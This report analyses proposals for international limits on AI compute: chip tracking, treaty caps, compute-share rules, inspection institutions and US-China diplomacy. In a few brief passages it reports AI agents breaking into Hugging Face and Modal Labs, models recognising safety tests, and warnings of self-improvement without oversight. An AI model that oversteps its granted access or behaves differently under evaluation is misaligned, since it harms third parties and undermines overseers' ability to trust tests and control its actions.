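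A chip in a secret data centre might never respond to a signal check. Regulators would then know to visit the registered owner, but not where the chip had gone. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, therefore recommends combining signal checks with physical inspections. CSET expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a manageable price, but warns that people have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. It recommends that an independent body run the servers and that a single organisation be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands.

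Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a training cluster with ties to China, so location checks can't replace customer checks or inspections of what the chips are doing. They can still show that a chip has left the building where inspectors expected to find it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require exporters to have a way to verify where advanced chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. On December 8, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that the annual defence bill now included it, and cited Bloomberg, which expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days.

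Under the March version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It could choose signal checks, on-site audits or other methods, so the act could take effect without signal checks. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepted certificates from American companies that kept secure control of their chips.

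Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move chips back before the inspectors arrive, so random visits would be a much stronger check. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill against fears of remote control by noting that it doesn't require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops chips working outside an approved area. Leaving these out makes the bill easier for chip buyers to accept, but a regulator could learn that a chip was missing and be unable to disable it.

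In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that tracking was feasible. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. His account fits IAPS's findings, so the limits that CSET describes are a stronger objection to tracking than doubts about its feasibility.

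The act would help with export controls more than with a treaty, because it covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An agreement between the two countries would need a registry of the American chips that the act leaves out and the Chinese-made chips that American law can't regulate. Each government would also have to assume that the other might extract the keys from its own chips, which is much easier for a state than for a smuggler.

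### What a starting inventory would have to achieve

Before an agreement took effect, each side would want to know that the other's undeclared chips couldn't complete a forbidden run. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations in a year, which gives the largest number of chips that could safely stay missing:

| Forbidden run | H100s that could finish it in a year | Share of the world's 20.2 million |
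|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 0.004% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 0.04% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 0.4% |

These limits are strict because they assume that one violator holds all the missing chips and can use them together. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate of a million unaccounted-for chips is more than ten times the limit for the 10^27 threshold. Current estimates are not nearly good enough for an agreement at any of these thresholds.

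Scher and Thiergart would build the inventory from owners' declarations, physical counts and factory records. The early stages could go quickly because, by Epoch AI's estimate, five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors could compare those companies' declarations with the chip makers' sales records, then count a random sample of racks. Most of the effort would go into resellers, small cloud companies, smuggled chips and military sites. A government could offer an amnesty to owners who declared chips they had obtained illegally, but past smugglers would then go unpunished.

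Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years, so most chips sold by the end of 2026 would be out of commercial use by 2032. A state hiding chips could keep spares, or run its chips less hard so they last longer.

In the meantime, hidden chips could become more useful. If the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every nine months, it would fall 64-fold in four and a half years, and 10,000 old H100s could then do what takes 640,000 today. An agreement that slowed research might also slow this trend, but inspectors couldn't count on old chips becoming harmless before they failed.

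Governments could make a later inventory of chips easier by registering new ones now. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and a registry opened in January 2027, chips sold before then would make up about 16% of all the computing power sold by January 2029. Inspectors would still have to find those older chips, but they would have reliable records for the rest.

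## What would an agreement to limit compute contain?

Most published proposals for limiting compute would cap the number of operations used to train any one model. Newer proposals would limit the share of a company's chips that can be used to make AI more capable, whatever the size of each training run. A training cap is simpler to state, but unless the agreement also restricts research, better training methods will let developers build more capable models without exceeding the cap. Limiting the share of chips restricts research directly, but someone has to decide which work counts as making AI more capable.

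### Four caps

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which give thresholds. The lowest cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's researchers fear that superintelligence (AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks) would cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. The highest cap is in both *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*.

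| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Approval or licence needed above | Computing speed forbidden above | Computing speed under oversight above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement* | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of older models | 10^22 FLOP | None given | 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
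| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, and changes that raise a model's capability | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would break the first two agreements and need a licence under the other two. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any publicly known model, since Grok 4, the largest, used about 5 × 10^26. By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025.

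The speed limits can bind before the caps do. If the limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to the rated speed of a training cluster, then at 40% utilisation the cluster would reach the cap after

10^27 ÷ (10^19 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds,

or about eight years. In one year it could perform only about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. A cluster at Aguirre's limit would reach the same cap in less than ten months. Colossus 2 is about 15 times faster than Aguirre's limit and 150 times faster than Miotti's, so even the more permissive proposals might require its owner to divide it up.

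Proposed compute thresholds have changed a great deal in a short time. Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and proposed a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, a millionth of the later cap in *A Narrow Path*. Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found other proposals at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Some of these would have let a single international laboratory train with more compute than anyone else. Tolga Bilge's draft, for example, reserved training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and banned everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

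MIRI accepts that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and calls its own thresholds guesses. The proposals differ by a factor of a thousand mainly because they include different margins of safety. Negotiators would have little evidence for choosing between them.

### Inside the strictest draft

The MIRI draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead it. MIRI suggests several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a record of solved alignment problems that goes back years. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

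#### Training

A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing, and the developer could use only training methods from an approved list. The agreement's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

The threshold for requiring approval is low. Training a model with a billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens would cross it, so a French university training a small language model might need permission from Washington and Beijing. The technical body could exempt fields it considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars, and let some exempted projects exceed even 10^24 FLOP.

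People could keep using existing models. Developers could train them further, but only up to 10^23 FLOP, or about 170 billion tokens for a model with 100 billion parameters. The draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so nobody can lower the total by switching number formats. A negotiated text would also need a rule for adding up a series of small runs on the same model.

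#### The 16-chip line

Within 120 days, each member would have to locate every group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into someone else's building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. This is the only one of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared that would gather chips in this way.

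Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which puts the line above what hobbyists own. At 40% utilisation, they perform

16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

An unmonitored set of chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for approval, and five years to reach 10^24, the threshold for the ban. MIRI's own figures are 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. On either estimate, the owner could cross the approval threshold within three weeks without telling anyone, but would need years to reach the ban.

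Ten owners could combine their sets and reach 10^24 in about six months at the slower rate. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they work on the same job or if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet service. It would also restrict research into training across scattered sites. Enforcement would depend on inspectors finding very small groups of chips, which is the task they are worst at.

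Sixteen H100s can also run a very large model, so the draft would allow a private group to keep using the strongest open-weight models without oversight. MIRI reasoned in 2025 that the models of the time did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence closer just by running. It said that if they could, an agreement would also have to control inference, with more invasive checks.

That assumption has not held up well. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in June that AI systems were getting close to improving themselves without human oversight. The company has an interest in how people see its models, but it also called for a coordinated pause or slowdown, which would restrain its own business. If the warning is right, a cap on training alone would miss much of the work that leads to the next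 model.

#### Research

Better methods would weaken a cap even if everyone obeyed it. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single discovery can save more. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about 7.2.

A fixed cap on training compute would slow AI progress but not halt it. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. With threefold yearly gains from better methods, developers have had the equivalent of 15 times as much compute each year. A cap would leave only the threefold gain, and possibly less, because researchers need compute to test new methods.

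For this reason the draft also restricts four kinds of research:

- much better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose models
- training across unmonitored sites, or in ways designed to evade the thresholds
- improved manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would class each restricted project as prohibited or controlled, and its staff could monitor the controlled ones. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. To check this, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 research staff, which seems manageable, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

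The boundary between encouraged and restricted research would be hard to police. The draft encourages research on drug discovery and restricts research that makes general-purpose training much cheaper. Suppose a team developing drugs finds a way to train its model with half the usual data. That finding could fall into both categories, so the team would have to report it through a secure channel and wait for a ruling. US law on nuclear secrets is a precedent, since it treats some information as restricted from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. But US courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. A 1979 case against a magazine might have decided the question, but the government dropped it.

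The restrictions on research are the weakest part of the draft, because forbidden research may need only a few people and ordinary computers, whereas a forbidden training run needs a large group of chips. MIRI says it is not enthusiastic about restricting research but considers it unavoidable. If MIRI is right that the compute cap fails without these restrictions, doubts about enforcing them apply to the whole agreement.

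#### Non-members and leavers

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. People in those countries could still rent monitored chips from members, although MIRI notes that members could end these rentals too.

If a country inside or outside the agreement appeared to be building superintelligence, members would first use measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project, seize the chips or attack the data centre. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the American and Chinese governments would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. MIRI bases this permission to use force on the right to self-defence, which it reads broadly enough to cover a pre-emptive strike on an AI project.

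A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. That might work for a middle-sized country, but if the United States or China decided to leave, nobody could make it give up its chips without risking a war. The draft mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's clusters, but does not adopt them.

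#### Lost benefits and concentrated power

MIRI concedes that its plan would give up useful AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Existing models and narrow applications would continue, so the loss would be the benefits of more capable general models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says these benefits could include faster economic growth and cures for diseases.

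How much that loss matters depends on how large the danger is. MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable. It cites a survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at all tasks, though the majority put the chance lower. Someone who thinks the risk is small, or that a halt would only move the work to secret projects, has good reason to prefer a milder agreement.

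IFP would wait for evidence. It proposes that governments first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, then set thresholds for them. Companies would shift resources to other work only after crossing a threshold. MIRI argues that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a rule that takes effect only after one does may come too late. Both arguments have merit, and the choice is partly between accepting a definite loss early and taking an uncertain risk later.

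The draft would also give two governments great power. Each could veto any decision of the agreement's technical body, and the system might include ways to switch off chips remotely. Critics worry that officials would use these powers for surveillance or to hold back rivals. MIRI replies that without an agreement, a private company may build superintelligence, leaving between one and ten people in control of it. That reply persuades only those who expect superintelligence soon and think its makers could control it, whereas the governments would have their powers from the first day.

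### A threshold that starts an audit

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, would have national AI safety institutes choose a compute threshold and revise it over time, rather than set a fixed cap. The institutes would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state where the developer worked would have to make the developer stop.

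The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. It has no exemption for an international laboratory.

If the institutes set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the start-up with a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could continue if it passed audits. The treaty would therefore sacrifice fewer benefits than a low cap would. But it would leave an efficient model below the threshold unexamined unless the institutes noticed the problem and lowered the threshold.

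The agreement would depend heavily on what the audits can show. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AISI as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and certification has become harder as models get better at recognising tests. Researchers also disagree about who should have to prove what. Luca Righetti wants tests convincing enough that a bad result would persuade policymakers to intervene. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety, ideally by explaining how their models reach conclusions. They acknowledge that no developer can do this at present, so a strict version of their standard would work much like a ban.

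The proposed treaty does not fully settle whether training may continue while an institute is undecided about a model's risk. It says that the institutes should be convinced that the risk is acceptable, but requires a pause when they determine that it is unacceptable. An institute might reach neither conclusion, and this may be the most common result for frontier models, so a final text would have to cover that case.

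### The Pacing the Frontier letter

By mid-2026, some people building frontier models wanted a way to slow down. On July 28, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

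In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted governments to prepare these tools but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter is good evidence that many insiders expect automated research to speed up soon, but it does not show that they agree on what to do about it.

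A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents also got into a second company, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its training and that developers might have to pace their work. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to the others. This is the dilemma in the headline and the main argument for a common rule.

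In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

### Limiting how companies use their chips

The letter did not say what the tools should be. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests four rules for American companies. They think these rules could later become international. They work at the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its detailed scenarios of AI development, and they describe the ideas as tentative and the product of less than a week's work.

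| Rule | Example | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | All compute goes to serving customers | Whether any chips are doing other work |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research in the open | How the company divides its chip-hours |
| Only older models may automate AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models the researchers use |
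| Limit on total risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | The company's case that its work is safe |

The second rule would leave at most 5% of compute for everything else, including training. It would also avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, because companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company could still use that share to make its models more capable, but its competitors would benefit too.

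Lifland and colleagues consider the fourth rule the best in principle and the hardest to carry out. Their example is surprisingly permissive, since a risk of 1% a month adds up to more than 11% over a year, which is higher than the figure MIRI calls intolerable. Assessors would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, so two honest teams could easily differ by a factor of ten.

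#### Counting chip-hours

Two members of the same group have since worked out how a company could show where its compute goes. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe four steps:

1. The company logs the chip-hours used by every job, along with the type of chip, the person or account responsible, and the data. For work done by running a model, it also records which model it was and, for most types, whether the output feeds into training.
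2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods, its likely errors and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group.
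4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

One illustration shows how a hypothetical company might divide its compute with and without a pacing rule. Without limits, 64% goes to research that makes AI more capable and 2% to answering customers whose conversations the company then uses for training, for a total capabilities share of 66%. Serving other customers takes 19%, and the rest goes to safeguards and other research or sits idle. Under the pacing rule, the capabilities share falls to 20% and the customers' share rises to 51%.

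Such a shift would answer part of the objection about lost benefits, since people would get much more use out of existing models while the next ones came more slowly. It would also cover the internal use of AI to do AI research, which a cap on training would leave out.

A limit on the share of compute a company can use for capabilities research weakens as the company buys more chips. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces this research by a factor of 3.3. But if the company's total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, in line with the world's, its capabilities research would return to the old level after about 15 months. Even 20% of Colossus 2 is 300,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about ten days. Governments would have to keep lowering the share, or combine the limit with a cap on training or on the number of chips.

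#### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen admit they cannot give a precise definition. They would count any work that makes AI more capable, even if the work also makes AI safer. Under this rule, a method that helps a model follow instructions more reliably would probably fall within the 20%, although safety researchers might value it highly. A looser rule would let a company relabel much of its ordinary research as safety work. Dean and Larsen argue that the exact line matters little as long as nobody can use the compute on the permitted side to make large capability gains, but checking this requires the same difficult judgements.

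Dean and Larsen also list ways to cheat. Executives could lie, or a group of employees could deceive the executives. A company could move research to chips that its logs don't cover, such as a contractor's. Some of this could happen without any plan to deceive, if staff under pressure to meet a target judge each doubtful project in their own favor. Dean and Larsen would therefore have companies publish their figures where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial reports.

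They conclude that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but estimate that extra auditing measures in their proposed system could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, nearly a third more than it was allowed. That error would be tolerable in a rule meant to slow everyone down somewhat. Rival governments would find it harder to accept, particularly as each would have to trust logs written by the other side's companies (see the earlier section on inspection).

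### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a slowdown shared by rival powers is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that still allows research on aligning and controlling AI.

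Under the main terms that Rodriguez and Cox set out, each country would regulate its own companies, and every member could verify what the others were doing. The deal would begin with the United States and China and eventually take in all countries with major AI programmes or important parts of the chip supply chain. They estimate the initial cost of verification hardware at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% on the cost of each new data centre.

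Rodriguez and Cox also say that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1% would be about 200,000 H100s, 25 times the number needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a year. An agreement that relied on a strict cap of 10^26 FLOP would fail if one violator held all of them. Plan A is less vulnerable, because the open projects would have about 99 times as much compute and a secret project could not keep up. That protection would shrink if the open projects slowed down greatly or the secret one found a much better method.

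The MIRI draft would ban the publication of dangerous advances, whereas Plan A would have companies make their research public. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* explains that this openness is meant to prevent companies from hiding a dangerous breakthrough and any government from secretly training a model to be loyal to it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes it as a way to learn which developments are frightening and stop them. But countries and groups outside the agreement could read the same papers, so publishing works best if they have few chips. Secrecy is most effective if few people already know the methods.

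To discourage either side from breaking the deal, each would put its newest computers where the other could destroy them. A side that broke the agreement could then lose the machines it needed to race ahead. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that this would also let either power cripple the other's economy at will, so leaders would be accepting a definite danger from a rival to avoid an uncertain one from AI. If American hospitals, banks and factories came to depend on AI more than Chinese ones, for example, China might gain by destroying both sides' chips in a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

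The two governments could limit the danger by placing only their chips for frontier research within each other's reach and keeping at home the chips that serve hospitals and banks. But the same chips can do both kinds of work, so each government would need to be confident that the other was not using its protected chips to train the next frontier model.

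## Who would run shared thresholds, and will the main powers join?

No international body outside the European Union can set a compute threshold, and the United States and China have not agreed on one. In 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but President Trump opposes global AI rules. The institutions researchers have proposed differ mainly in who could change the threshold and what would happen to a country that ignored it.

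### The institutions on offer

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, describes four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each could build on the one before, and in each, access to advanced chips is a main reason to take part.

The loosest arrangement is a set of national laws that states gradually align. A developer would at first only notify its government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment as well, and eventually might need approval before starting. Each state would keep its own threshold. Belfield wrote in 2024 that existing thresholds were all around 10^26 FLOP, but the European and US thresholds differed by a factor of ten.

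The second is an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would write common standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help members benefit from AI. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a milder version, closer to the International Civil Aviation Organization, in which the agency would certify each country's regulator and leave the regulator to deal with companies. That intrudes less on sovereignty, but China would have to rely on an American regulator's account of American companies, and vice versa.

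A Secure Chips Agreement would add a penalty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules (an earlier section covers chips as a reward for joining).

In the fourth, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would train frontier models itself at a few heavily guarded sites. It would begin with a pilot, absorb the remaining projects, and negotiate with adversaries only at the end. The case for it rests largely on security. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. He also considers a joint project less adversarial than a national one. Beijing might consider it just as adversarial, since the partners would be setting limits for their own project while keeping chips from China.

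In a newer framework, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. An audit shows whether a developer kept to a limit, but someone still has to set and revise that limit. If the United States and China adopted such constraints between themselves, they would presumably have to do that jointly.

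The table gives the most natural arrangement for each option, judging by the national, nuclear or bilateral model behind it.

| Option | Who sets the number | How it changes | What a violator faces | What a non-member faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned national laws | Each state | Each state's own procedure, in months or years | Domestic fines and orders | Nothing new |
| International AI Agency | The members, advised by its experts | A vote of the members | A public finding; loss of the agency's help | No help or certification |
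| Secure Chips Agreement | The agency's members, with chip suppliers holding most of the influence | A vote, or a decision by the suppliers | No new chips | No new chips |
| Allied partnership | The partner governments | Agreement among a few partners | Exclusion from the project | Whatever access the partners offer |
| US–China limits with audits | Both governments, each with a veto | As fast as both agree | The other side resumes development | Chip controls or pressure from both powers |

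Belfield accepts that the case for all four designs weakens if better algorithms or training spread across separate sites reduce the need for huge data centres. Both have advanced since he wrote. His designs still fit the largest training runs but would do less to control the smaller runs that follow.

### How fast could a shared number change?

A number in a treaty would start going out of date before the treaty took effect. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months and the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a delay has these effects:

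| Time needed to change the number | Fall in the compute needed for a given capability | Growth in the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 18 months | 4-fold | 11-fold |
| 5 years | About 100-fold | About 3,000-fold |

The NPT would be a poor model for revising a threshold. Any amendment needs approval from a majority of its parties, including every recognised nuclear power and every party on the IAEA's board, and governments must then ratify it. The parties have never amended the treaty. A compute threshold in the main text of a similar agreement might well be permanent.

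The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster procedure. A two-thirds vote of its parties, including majorities of both developing and developed countries, can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. The change binds all parties about six months later, without new ratification.

The United States and China would be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI. Each would probably want a veto, which either could use to block changes to the threshold. An agreement could avoid this by having the threshold fall automatically, for example by halving every nine months unless the members vote to stop it. A veto could then block only the decision to stop. However, if algorithmic progress slowed, the falling threshold would keep subjecting harmless models to the rules until everyone agreed to end the schedule.

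Even a quick procedure helps only if officials use it. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, but has left it at 10^25 despite planning an update in 2025.

### Where the nuclear comparison helps and where it misleads

The comparison with nuclear controls works best for the supply chain. Frontier training, like uranium enrichment, needs scarce equipment that inspectors can count. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, describes large-scale compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

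An inspectorate can also start small, as the IAEA did. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It now has 178 member states and carries out intrusive inspections. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, September 2026) points to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed to govern. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü used to run the international chemical weapons inspectorate.

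Critics of an IAEA for AI object that states don't agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957. Belfield replies that the main governments already see a national security problem and that model evaluations will provide the missing evidence. Evaluations have since provided a good deal of it, particularly on cyberattacks. Governments can accept that evidence and still draw opposite conclusions, because a state may also want to be the first to have a model that can break into hardened networks.

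Another objection to the comparison with nuclear material is that AI is software. Belfield answers that training is physical, which is a fair defence of controls on training. But the comparison fails once training ends, because a thief can copy stolen weights without limit, unlike stolen enriched uranium.

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the approximate amount from which someone might make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The agency has used that figure for decades, but no compute threshold could stay useful for that long.

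Critics also call the IAEA a failure. Belfield disagrees, citing its record on safeguards and on spotting violations. North Korea's case supports both views. Inspectors detected discrepancies in its plutonium declaration in 1992, but the country still announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI inspectorate could likewise catch a violator without being able to stop it.

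The NPT also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the others gave up the option of building them. A cap on training, by contrast, would bind the leading countries' own developers from the first day. For the United States and China, the closer precedents are the treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited each other's missiles. Washington and Moscow already had thousands of warheads each, so a small violation changed little, whereas a hidden training run might matter much more.

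### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they created a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting of the dialogue due by November. ("Super intelligence" here means AI in general.) Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, describes China's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent misuse of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

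It is unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a good test case because both companies are American, but the same thing could happen across a border. To use the channel consistently, the two governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be, which would be a kind of shared AI threshold, though one based on harm.

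On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same report.

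#### The "minimum guardrails" report

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

China's official accounts don't support this. Xinhua, the state news agency, published one in English (Xiong 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*) and a fuller one in Chinese (Yang and Wang 2026, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*). In both, Xi calls for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and Trump calls for more cooperation on super intelligence. The only joint commitment in either text is to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Neither mentions guardrails, compute or inspections.

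Bessent gave a different account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Later in the interview he described a narrower agreement, that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The Xinhua readouts don't mention either version. Neither version would limit training, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

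As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed on a compute threshold, a cap or any system of inspection.

#### How far apart they are

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he also said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. Trump's objection rules out a worldwide treaty more clearly than it does a deal with Xi.

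China has given up little so far by taking Xi's position. Neither readout contains an offer to admit inspectors or restrain Chinese developers, and shared limits could suit China, as the country with less compute. Chinese law contains no compute threshold that China could offer to align with anyone else's.

The chip dispute makes a bargain harder. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy. This suggests that American chips would be a weak reward for accepting limits.

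Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will have to divide their attention there between AI and tariffs, because the current trade truce ends on January 10, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Any deal would also have to survive a change of leadership. An American treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and a president can drop a less formal agreement as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order.

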